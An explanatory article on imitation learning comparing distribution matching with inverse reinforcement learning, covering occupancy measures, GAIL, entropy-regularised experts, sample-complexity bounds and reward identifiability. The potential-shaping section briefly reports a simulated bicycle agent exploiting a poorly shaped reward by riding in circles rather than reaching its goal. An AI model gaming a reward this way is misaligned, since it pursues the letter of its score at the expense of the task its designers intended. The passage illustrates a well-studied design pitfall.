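# Recovering a reward function versus matching distributions in imitation learning

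## What it means to match a distribution and to recover a reward

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from *demonstrations* by an *expert*, human or machine. A demonstration records the sequence of situations the expert passed through, usually with the actions the expert took. The approach suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a numerical score for driving well, with the right weights on speed, following distance and lane changes. A learner can try to reach the same situations and take the same actions as often as the expert does. Or it can try to work out what score the expert was pursuing, and then pursue that score itself. The second method takes more work,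 and researchers disagree about when the extra work is worthwhile.

In *Infer and Adapt*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2023) both imitated a gait and recovered a reward function, using a simulated version of the two-legged robot Cassie. They first trained a controller to track reference motions on flat ground, which would have been enough if the robot only had to walk there. From recordings of that controller they inferred a reward function, and alongside it trained a second controller whose gait looked the same as the first one's. They then used the inferred reward to help train new controllers on rough terrain, where the robot's average forward speed roughly doubled (on gravel, from 0.41 to 0.91 metres per second).

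This is a less clear win for the longer route than it sounds, because Wu and colleagues did not use the inferred score alone on the gravel. They added it to a hand-written score for moving forward, staying upright and saving effort, and compared the sum with the hand-written score by itself, but not with the first controller carried over to the gravel. The robot also began to hop, so they added three more terms to steady it. This leaves open the engineer's question of what the teacher's score adds if the robot already walks like its teacher.

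### States, policies and rewards

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. For Cassie, it is mainly the positions and velocities of its joints. An *action* is what the controller does next. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. Gravel changes the dynamics because the same leg push leads to different next states. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

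The score is the *reward* r(s, a), a number for each action in each state. Since most tasks go on for many steps, researchers add the rewards up, with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected total is the *return*:

G(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for the policy with the highest return. Imitation learning starts with the reward missing.

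To compare a learner with an expert, one needs a record of where each of them spends its time. The *occupancy measure* is that record, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one, though some papers leave it out. Summing ρ(s, a) over the actions gives the *state distribution* d(s), the share of time in each state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot stays upright for ten steps, then falls and never gets up. Its discounted share of time upright is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 0.65. If each upright step earns a reward of 1, the return is 0.65 divided by 1 − γ, which is 0.1, or about 6.5.

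The same division works for any reward, because the return is just a weighted sum over the occupancy measure:

G(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under any reward, as long as the dynamics stay the same. The occupancy measure also determines the policy. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of imitation from states alone, gives the formula π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / d(s). The formula is undefined in states the expert never reaches, because d(s) is zero there.

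### How far apart two distributions are

In practice a learner's occupancy measure never equals the expert's exactly, so its designers need a number for the mismatch. Such a number is a *divergence*: zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The commonest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

which depends on the order of its arguments. With the expert first it is the *forward* KL, D(expert ‖ learner). With the learner first it is the *reverse* KL, D(learner ‖ expert).

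If an expert passes an obstacle on the left or right with equal probability and a learner goes left 99% of the time, the forward KL, using natural logarithms, is 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. The reverse KL is about 0.64. If the expert instead goes left 99% of the time and the learner splits evenly, the two values switch. Forward KL heavily penalizes a learner for neglecting something the expert does, while reverse KL heavily penalizes it for doing things the expert hardly ever does.

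### Three ways to learn from demonstrations

*Behavioural cloning* learns a policy from expert demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning, with the state as input and the expert's action as the label. The learner does not act in the environment during training. Burnwal and colleagues write the objective as a forward KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's action distributions, averaged over the states in the demonstrations. Its weakness is that it averages only over these states. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that small errors carry the learner into states that the demonstrations rarely or never contain, where it makes larger errors and drifts further.

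*Distribution matching* also produces a policy, but it compares the states the policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. The learner usually has to act in the real environment or a simulator to provide data for estimating its occupancy measure. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) describes the common choice of minimising the reverse KL, which is the same as maximising the return with the reward log( ρᴱ(s, a) / ρ(s, a) ), where ρᴱ is the expert's occupancy measure and ρ is the learner's. Some methods, including generative adversarial imitation learning, estimate the ratio with a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell the expert's data from the learner's. The log ratio serves as a reward during training, but it changes whenever the learner's policy changes. Once the match is perfect, it is zero on everything the expert does, so there is nothing left to maximise.

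If the demonstrations lack actions, a learner can match the state distribution alone. Burnwal and colleagues point out that the expert's dynamics can then differ from the learner's, as when the expert is a robot with a lighter load or a fuller battery. The definition of matching therefore doesn't require the expert and learner to share the same dynamics, although the guarantee above applies only when they do.

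*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) takes demonstrations and an assumption about how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward, and it usually also needs the dynamics or a simulator. It returns a reward function, normally with a policy that does well on it. A *recovered reward* here means a fixed function that remains usable without that policy. Many reward functions can fit the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this problem degeneracy and proposed picking a reward that separates the expert's policy as widely as possible from worse ones. Some differences between rewards are harmless, since doubling a reward or adding the correction known as potential shaping never changes the best policy. Other differences do change it, and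 Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that they may do so only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

The literature does not use these labels consistently. Gammelli and colleagues divide imitation learning into cloning and IRL, with no separate category for matching, and Azad and colleagues list generative adversarial imitation learning among the IRL methods. A paper with "inverse reinforcement learning" in its title does not necessarily produce a reusable reward.

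### Experts who do not always choose the best action

If an IRL method assumes that the expert is perfect, one mistake in the demonstrations rules out the true reward. People often make mistakes, so most modern IRL assumes an *entropy-regularised expert*, who is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) brought this idea to IRL to handle noisy records of real navigation and driving.

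Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The model gives the expert a bonus for spreading its choices, so that it maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

where α sets the size of the bonus. For a single decision between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, the solution is to choose each with probability proportional to exp(reward/α). With α equal to 1 the expert picks the better action 73 percent of the time. With α equal to 0.1 it almost never picks the worse one.

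A perfect expert's choices show which action is better but not by how much. Under the entropy model, which also allows for mistakes, the frequency of each choice shows both. In the example, the logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, which is the difference between the two rewards. Results on what demonstrations can determine depend heavily on this property. The drawback is that the model treats every mistake as random, so if a driver habitually brakes too late, the method will infer that the driver prefers to brake late.

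Gleave and Toyer caution that the bonus should cover only the *causal entropy*, which is the randomness in the expert's own choices given what the expert knew at the time. A bonus for the randomness of the whole trajectory would also reward the expert for actions with uncertain outcomes, and so for taking risks.

### Where the disagreement began

Inferring an objective from behaviour is an older idea than machine learning from demonstrations. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem for control systems in 1964, and Ng and Russell produced the first version for the setting of states, actions and rewards described above. Ng and Russell proposed using it to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. The second use clearly requires the reward, but whether the first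 does is disputed.

The usual argument for recovering a reward is that a reward is the best description of a task. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer on IRL, quotes Ng and Russell's paper to this effect. Abbeel and Ng make the same claim in their own paper, calling the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They say the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes this, and they do not try to prove it.

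Their own test problem, a grid of 128 by 128 cells, illustrates succinctness. A policy must specify an action for each of the 16,384 cells. The reward depends only on which of 64 large blocks a cell lies in, and most blocks have zero reward, so a few numbers describe it. For transferability, Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, is likely to make a learned policy unusable while the reward carries over. This is convincing for the expert's true reward, but an algorithm returns one of many rewards that fit, and a further argument is needed to show that this one also carries over.

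For their algorithm, Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as being in the right lane or having just hit another car. They measure each policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. The policy's return is the sum of these totals with the same weights. If a learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, its return is also within ε of the expert's, for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

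The algorithm reduces that distance in rounds. Each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy that is optimal for those weights. It stops when the margin is below ε. A designer can then choose among the policies, or mix them to get as near as possible to the expert's totals. The weights in each round are a guess at the reward, but the algorithm uses them only to find the next policy. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations and "not on recovering the true underlying reward function".

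In the grid experiment, Abbeel and Ng's method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three simple methods of copying actions, which they attributed to the compact description of the reward. This is evidence against copying actions but little evidence against distribution matching, because feature matching is a coarse form of distribution matching. If every state-action pair has its own feature, matching the feature totals means matching the occupancy measure. Abbeel and Ng end their paper by suggesting that one might constrain the policy's visitation rates directly.

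Gleave and Toyer show how closely distribution matching and reward recovery can be connected. They consider the problem of finding the policy with the highest causal entropy among all policies that match the expert's feature expectations. The standard solution method assigns a Lagrange multiplier to each feature's matching constraint. At the solution, these multipliers are the weights of a reward for which the matching policy is optimal, once the entropy bonus is included. Solving the matching problem therefore produces a reward even when the goal was only to match the expert, and the remaining question is whether that reward is worth keeping.

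### What a reward might be for

Whether the learner needs to recover a reward depends on how the result will be used. If the learner will act in the same environment as the expert, a policy as good as the expert's is enough, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only that. A reward may still help in training, but it isn't needed once the policy is trained.

Acting under changed dynamics is harder, and it is the task for which Arora and Doshi recommend a reward. The expert's old distribution may be impossible to reach under the new dynamics, or no longer worth reaching. A reward can then guide retraining if it ranks actions correctly in states the expert may never have visited.

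Someone might also want a learner that outperforms the expert. A learner that matches the expert's distribution perfectly can't do this, because it gets exactly the expert's return. A learner trained on a recovered reward can if the expert pursued the right goal imperfectly and the method distinguished that goal from the expert's mistakes. In the Cassie experiment, the controller from the IRL stage scored 482.87 per episode against the expert's 447.2, an 8 percent gain, though their walks showed no visible difference.

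Lastly, people may want to read a reward without acting on it, to learn what an expert cares about or to check what a machine is about to optimise. Abbeel and Ng could do this with their simulated cars, where the weights learned from a careful driver were negative for collisions and positive for the right lane, although their theory gave no guarantees about the weights. Wu and colleagues' reward was a neural network, and the standard attribution method produced nothing meaningful when applied to it directly, so they trained a simpler network to approximate it and read that one.

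## Why matching is enough when the environment does not change

If the learner acts in the same environment as the expert, under the same dynamics, matching the expert's occupancy measure guarantees the expert's return under every reward on states and actions, including the intended reward that nobody could specify. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned why IRL should learn a reward at all, since researchers often judge an IRL algorithm by how well a policy trained on its reward behaves. They then proved that a standard form of IRL, followed by reinforcement learning, is an indirect way of matching occupancy measures.

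### One occupancy measure, one policy

The formula π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / d(s) would be little use if several policies could share an occupancy measure. They cannot, except by differing in states they never visit. The reason is a bookkeeping rule that every occupancy measure obeys:

d(s) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a) P(s | s′, a)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s, P is the dynamics, and the sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a. The time a policy spends in a state comes either from starting there or from arriving there.

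Any non-negative ρ that obeys the rule gives a policy π through the formula. Replacing ρ(s′, a) with d(s′) π(a|s′) in the rule leaves a set of linear equations in d alone. Since γ is below 1, they have exactly one solution, which is the state distribution of π. So ρ is the occupancy measure of π. Any other policy with this occupancy measure must also satisfy the formula, so it is the same as π wherever d(s) is above zero. Ho and Ermon take this result from earlier work by Syed and colleagues, and state it without the exception for unvisited states. The exception is harmless when the dynamics are fixed, because a learner that matches the expert never reaches those states either.

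A policy that nearly matches the expert's distribution earns nearly the same return. If the differences |ρ − ρᴱ| add up to δ over all state-action pairs, and the reward lies between −1 and 1, the two returns differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, they differ by at most 2, where possible returns range from −100 to 100.

### How inverse reinforcement learning turns into matching

Ho and Ermon assume an entropy-regularised expert and ask which policy results from running IRL and then running reinforcement learning on the resulting reward. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The argument below is in terms of rewards, with α set to 1 and every total multiplied by 1 − γ.

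For a given reward r, reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus finds the occupancy measure that maximises

H(ρ) + Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a), where H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s, a) log( ρ(s, a) / d(s) )

H(ρ) is the causal entropy, since ρ(s, a)/d(s) is just the policy. IRL looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy:

minimise over r the maximum over ρ of: H(ρ) + Σ r(s, a) ( ρ(s, a) − ρᴱ(s, a) )

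The next step swaps the order of the minimum and the maximum. That is legitimate here because H is concave, the other term is linear in both ρ and r, and the bookkeeping rule makes the set of valid occupancy measures convex and bounded. After the swap, the choice of ρ comes first and the reward responds to it. If ρ is below ρᴱ at some pair, a huge positive reward there drives the total down without limit. If ρ is above ρᴱ, a huge negative reward does the same. Only ρ = ρᴱ escapes, so the whole problem is equivalent to this one:

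maximise H(ρ) subject to ρ(s, a) = ρᴱ(s, a) for every s and a

A Lagrange multiplier measures how much the optimal value of the objective changes when a constraint is shifted slightly. This problem has one constraint for each state-action pair, and r(s, a) is the multiplier for the constraint on (s, a).

The last step is to run reinforcement learning on the recovered reward. Ho and Ermon show that the entropy term H is strictly concave, so only one occupancy measure can be optimal for that reward, and it is the expert's. Without the entropy term, this step would fail, because a reward of zero everywhere would be a valid IRL solution and would make all policies equally good.

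The multiplier measures the difference in reward needed to move a policy away from the even choice that the entropy bonus favours. For example, if the expert faces a single decision and picks action A 80 percent of the time and action B 20 percent, the recovered reward for A exceeds the reward for B by log 4, about 1.39. If the expert never picked B, the difference would have to be infinite.

Older IRL algorithms reach this solution using a method Gleave and Toyer call dual ascent. They solve the reinforcement learning problem for the current reward weights, adjust the weights slightly to narrow the gap with the expert, and repeat until the weights settle. Ho and Ermon object that every round requires solving an entire reinforcement learning problem.

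Exact matching has its own difficulty, which is that demonstrations are finite. In a large environment the recordings contain only a tiny share of the possible pairs, and an exact match to the recordings would forbid all the others. Ho and Ermon therefore add a convex penalty ψ(r) that makes some rewards more expensive than others. By a similar argument, IRL followed by reinforcement learning now maximises H(ρ) minus the mismatch

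D(ρ, ρᴱ) = maximum over r of: Σ r(s, a) ( ρᴱ(s, a) − ρ(s, a) ) − ψ(r)

The mismatch between learner and expert is the largest margin by which any reward can favour the expert, after subtracting a penalty for that reward. This measure depends on the penalty chosen. A constant penalty gives exact matching. A penalty that is zero for weighted sums of chosen features, with bounded weights, and infinite for all other rewards gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. Feature matching scales to large environments, but it may fail to imitate the expert if the features cannot express the expert's behaviour.

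### The algorithm, and why its reward vanishes

Ho and Ermon's own penalty leads to generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. It allows almost any reward, and the mismatch it produces is the best score a discriminator can reach when telling the expert's pairs from the learner's. If D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert, the score is

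Σ ρᴱ(s, a) log D(s, a) + Σ ρ(s, a) log( 1 − D(s, a) )

The maximum of the discriminator's objective is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which adds the KL divergences of the two distributions from their average. GAIL alternates between running the current policy to improve the discriminator D on the new data and taking a small reinforcement learning step with −log(1 − D) as the reward.

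Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk, using experts they had trained on the true cost functions. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. On the humanoid task, it equalled the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 percent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, moving a simple arm to a target. GAIL needed few demonstrations overall, but it took about as much interaction with the simulator as training the expert had.

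What is left of the reward at the end? At each pair, the discriminator maximises ρᴱ log D + ρ log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives

D(s, a) = ρᴱ(s, a) / ( ρᴱ(s, a) + ρ(s, a) )

Once the learner matches the expert, GAIL's optimal discriminator D outputs 0.5 at every state-action pair they visit. At all other pairs, the discriminator's training objective does not depend on D, so its value there is arbitrary. The reward −log(1 − D) is then log 2 at every visited pair, which leaves a new learner nothing to maximise. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that GAIL does not fully count as IRL because it does not recover the reward.

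The derivation, by contrast, yielded an informative reward because it included an entropy bonus. The bonus favours random choice, so the multipliers have to offset it to keep the policy at the expert's frequencies, and they therefore carry information about what the expert preferred. Ho and Ermon ran GAIL without the bonus on every task except the arm. Without a bonus to offset, a constant reward is a valid multiplier. A small bonus would keep the discriminator slightly away from 0.5, but it would also leave the policy slightly more random than the expert. Later algorithms such as AIRL and f-IRL try to keep a reward that can still be used after training.

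Two papers from 2019 further separated distribution matching from reward recovery. In one of them, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu introduced f-MAX, which replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with other f-divergences. They give the penalty ψ that produces each one, which places f-MAX inside Ho and Ermon's framework, apart from the entropy term. They also investigated why matching beats cloning when demonstrations are few. Cloning minimises a forward KL divergence and ignores which states the learner reaches, and either feature could explain its weaker performance. From experiments that separated the two, they concluded that matching the state distribution accounts for most of the advantage. They also trained simulated arms to push objects using state distributions written by hand, with no demonstrations and no reward.

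Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, removed the temporary reward as well. Reverse KL matching normally needs fresh data from the learner at every round to estimate the ratio of the two occupancy measures. Their algorithm, ValueDICE, writes the logarithm of that ratio as ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)], where ν is a learned function and the second term is its discounted expectation one step later. Along the learner's trajectories these differences cancel and leave only the value of ν at the start, so the objective needs only the expert's data and some starting states, and the policy can be trained on it directly. If the sole aim is to behave like the expert in the expert's environment, no reward is needed, even as an intermediate quantity.

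### What an imperfect match costs

In practice, learners do not match the expert exactly. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) bounds the resulting gap in return for tasks of T steps with rewards between −1 and 1 and no discounting. A *moment* here is the average of a function f over a policy's states and actions. Suppose the learner's and expert's moments differ by at most ε per step for every f in a class that contains half the true reward. Then their average true rewards differ by at most 2ε per step, so the learner's return is within 2εT of the expert's.

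Cloning compares the policies only on the expert's states, and its corresponding bound grows as εT². Swamy and colleagues show that both rates are the best possible in general. A path along a cliff illustrates why. One wrong step leaves the walker at the bottom for the rest of the run, with a loss of 1 per step. Suppose a cloned policy takes a wrong step with probability 0.001, and a run lasts 100 steps. The clone looks nearly perfect on the expert's states, but it falls in about one run in ten and spends an average of about 5 of the 100 steps at the bottom. Matching compares the policies on the states the learner reaches, so those 5 steps produce a mismatch of about 0.05. If training reduced the mismatch to 0.001, matching's bound would limit the loss to 0.2.

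A mismatch of 0.001 is harder to reach when it covers states as well as actions, and the learner needs access to the environment to measure it. If the expert can also say what it would do in the learner's states, Swamy and colleagues obtain a bound that grows as εHT, where H is roughly the number of steps the expert would need to recover from a mistake. H is as long as the run after a fall from a cliff, where recovery is impossible, but it may be very small for a car that has drifted within its lane. Copying actions is then much safer than the T² bound suggests.

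For these bounds to hold, the learner only has to do well against every f, without finding out which one was the true reward.

### States alone do not fix the policy

Matching only the state distribution d(s) may not determine the policy. For example, suppose three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, form a ring, and every run starts in one of them with equal probability. One policy always steps clockwise, from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0, and another always steps anticlockwise. Under both policies, each state has probability one third at every step, so the state distributions are identical. If the reward is 1 for each clockwise step and 0 otherwise, the clockwise policy has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, and the anticlockwise policy has a return of 0. A learner that matched the state distribution perfectly could learn either policy.

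The ambiguity does no harm if the true reward depends only on the state. The return is then Σ d(s) r(s) / (1 − γ), which is the same for both walkers. But someone has to know that the reward has this form, and they cannot learn it from the demonstrations.

The uniform start matters too. If every run began in state 0, with γ still at 0.9, the clockwise walker would have a discounted share of 0.33 in state 1 and 0.30 in state 2, and the anticlockwise walker would have the reverse. The distributions would differ, but so slightly that a learner with few demonstrations could easily miss the difference.

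Matching pairs of successive states removes the ambiguity. The clockwise walker divides its time equally among the transitions 0→1, 1→2 and 2→0, while the anticlockwise walker uses only 1→0, 2→1 and 0→2. These sets don't overlap, so a discriminator given transitions can separate the walkers from a single step. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) applies this idea by defining an occupancy measure over state transitions. It proves, as a counterpart to Ho and Ermon's theorem, that IRL with rewards on transitions, followed by reinforcement learning, yields the same transition occupancy measure as direct matching. But if two actions lead to the same next state and one uses twice the energy, recordings of states still cannot show which one the expert took.

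### Doing better than the expert

A learner that matches the expert exactly also reproduces its mistakes. In the single decision above, it would pick B one time in five. If B was a random slip, as the entropy-regularised model assumes, the recovered reward ranks A above B, and reinforcement learning without the entropy bonus picks A every time. Even then, a single decision does not require a reward, because always taking the expert's most frequent action gives the same result. Over many steps, the two methods can choose different actions, because the expert's frequencies also reflect how random it expects to be later, and training afresh on the reward removes that influence.

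This improvement depends on the model of mistakes being right. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire (2007) found another way to improve on the expert, which depends instead on knowing something about the reward. As Ho and Ermon present it, the reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The designer knows that more of each feature is good but not how much each one counts. The learner then looks for the policy with the best worst-case advantage:

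maximise over π the minimum over w of: Σᵢ wᵢ ( μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(expert) )

where μᵢ is the expected total of feature i. The worst weights put everything on the feature where the learner compares least well with the expert. By copying the expert the learner could secure an advantage of zero, so the best policy never does worse than that.

The method may do better than the expert. Suppose the expert, a driver, scores 0.7 on safety and 0.5 on progress, and another policy would score 0.9 and 0.6. That policy beats the expert by at least 0.1 on any weighted average of the two scores. If every gain in progress reduces safety, the method is guaranteed only to match the expert.

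The gain comes from knowing beforehand that safety and progress are both good. Abbeel and Ng's class of rewards allows negative weights, so any departure from the expert's feature totals is a loss under some reward in the class, and the policy with the best worst case is one that matches those totals. Swamy and colleagues assume a class with the same symmetry. A learner can therefore beat the expert without discovering the expert's reward, provided its designer can rule out enough rewards in advance. If the designer rules out the true reward by mistake, the guarantee is lost. The approach can also do badly with unsuitable features. In Ho and Ermon's experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, a version using Syed and Schapire's class did worse than choosing actions at random.

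### Good reward without matching or recovery

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that matching is sometimes impossible even when earning the expert's reward is easy. They study single-step tasks, in which the learner sees a question and gives an answer, with language models trained on correct solutions in mind. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct write-ups, and the learner needs only one. They assume that the true reward belongs to a known, finite set of candidates, and they let the expert choose among correct answers in any way.

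In the simplest example, the only candidate reward accepts every answer to every question, so a learner earns full reward without any demonstrations. But with infinitely many questions, no finite number of demonstrations is enough to learn how often the expert gives each answer.

Policies are usually fitted by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated answers, but this can fail even at earning reward. Suppose one candidate reward function rewards only the answer 0, and another rewards both 0 and 1. The expert always answers 0, so both candidates fit the data. A policy that maximises likelihood reproduces the answers it has seen, but on a new question it may answer 1, which only the second candidate rewards, even though 0 would earn reward under both.

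Joshi and colleagues' algorithm looks for answers that are safe in this sense. It starts with equal weight on every candidate reward and answers each question with the answer that is correct under the largest total weight of candidates. If the expert is always correct, the algorithm then discards every candidate under which the expert's answer is wrong, and doubles the weight of every candidate under which the expert's answer is correct but the learner's is wrong. The total weight never rises, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight, so at least as much weight is discarded as added. The true reward is never discarded, and its weight doubles with every mistake the learner makes. The number of mistakes is therefore at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, or 19 mistakes for a million candidates. A plain majority vote without the doubling can make a number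 of mistakes proportional to the number of candidates.

From this they derive how many demonstrations the learner needs to come within ε of the expert's expected reward. With N candidates, the number grows as (log N)/ε for a perfect expert and as (log N)/ε² in general. The learner may still not know which candidate is true after seeing these demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues stress that rewards in algorithms of this type, including Abbeel and Ng's and Syed and Schapire's, serve to distinguish the current policy from the expert's and need not explain the expert's behaviour.

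The result is theoretical so far. A direct implementation has to store a weight for every candidate, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters in a reward model. The analysis extends to tasks with many steps only if the dynamics are deterministic, because then a whole sequence of actions can count as one answer. Still, the result weakens the case for treating matching and reward recovery as the only two options, since an assumption about which rewards are possible can be enough by itself.

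### How many demonstrations each route needs

Recovering a reward might still be worthwhile in a fixed environment if it reduced the number of demonstrations needed. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) find that IRL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning only under certain conditions, even though IRL uses the dynamics, or samples from them, and cloning does not.

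They study entropy-regularised IRL with rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, and assume that different weights lead to different behaviour. They measure error by the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trajectories. If some reward in the class explains the expert exactly, this divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations cut it to about a tenth. Earlier results for IRL guaranteed only a rate of 1/√n, at which the same reduction would take a hundred times as many. If no reward in the class explains the expert exactly, the same rate applies to the excess over the divergence of the best reward in the class. The squared error in the recovered weights also shrinks as 1/n, and for deterministic dynamics they prove that no method can do substantially better.

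A 2024 analysis by Foster, Block and Misra, cited by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, showed that maximum-likelihood cloning also reaches a rate of d/n if d features describe the policy. The comparison therefore depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. Tasks like Abbeel and Ng's grid, where the reward is far more compact than the policy, favour IRL. Cloning is preferable if a few features describe the expert's policy directly and no reward in the chosen class produces it.

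Cloning and IRL can provably coincide. Cloning with a class of policies is the same problem as IRL with the class of rewards α log π(a|s), where π is a policy in that class and α is a scaling factor. Such a reward fits the expert perfectly but adds no information beyond the policy. An IRL method gains over cloning only if its reward class encodes something about the task, for example that the reward depends on few features.

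The advantage can be large when the reward used to score the learner belongs to the assumed class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then bound the learner's loss of return directly, without requiring its trajectories to resemble the expert's in every respect. With a suitably small entropy bonus, the bound shrinks as 1/√n. It remains useful in some continuous control problems where, as Simchowitz and colleagues showed in 2025, the error of behavior cloning can grow exponentially with the length of the task. But the proof compares the expert and the learner under the worst reward in the class, as Swamy and colleagues do, and the guarantee applies to the policy rather than the recovered reward. A learner that only has to act in the expert's environment can therefore discard the reward and keep the benefit.

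## What demonstrations reveal about a reward

Anyone who wants to interpret a recovered reward or use it in another environment needs to know how closely it resembles the expert's reward. More demonstrations are not enough to establish this, because many different rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour.

The extreme case is a constant reward, which fits any demonstrations because every policy is optimal under it. A reward of 1 for doing what the expert does and 0 for anything else also fits a perfect expert, who then earns the maximum at every step. This second reward explains very little, since it only lists the expert's actions.

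*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives every reward that fits a perfect expert. The best return available from each state, V(s), can be any number. The expert's actions must then earn exactly V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state, and every other action must earn less than this formula gives for it, by any amount. In states the expert never visits, the only limit is that going there must not give a higher return than what the expert did.

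### Potential shaping

In any environment, *potential shaping* changes the reward without changing which policies are optimal. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is a function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a way to guide a learner during training without changing the task.

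Other kinds of guidance can go wrong. In an example from Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a cyclist loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal worth 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a real case in 1998, where a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point. If the designer in Klassen's example instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, a step back loses an extra 3, so the round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

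The same cancellation happens in general. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the term left at the end of the sum shrinks to zero because γ is below 1. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, which preserves the best policy and the gap between its return and that of any other policy. The argument doesn't depend on the dynamics or the entropy bonus, so the result also holds for an entropy-regularised expert.

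Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping is the only change certain to be safe if the designer knows nothing more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to work by Porteus in 1975.

### All the rewards that fit a noisy expert

For an entropy-regularised expert, let V(s) be the most the expert can expect from state s onwards, including the entropy bonus. After choosing action a, it can expect

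Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

As in a single decision, the expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). With these probabilities, Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) is the same for every action in a state. Its average over the expert's choices is V(s) by definition, so it equals V(s) for each action. Substituting for Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

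The expert's true reward must have this form. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the converse also holds: if π gives every action positive probability, then any function of the state can serve as V, and the resulting reward makes π the optimal policy. If r is defined by the formula for some V, then r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] equals α log π(a|s) + V(s). Dividing by α, taking exponentials and summing over the actions gives exp(V(s)/α), because the probabilities add up to one. This is the equation that the optimal values for r must satisfy, and with γ below 1 it has only one solution. V is therefore the optimal value function for r, and π is the corresponding policy.

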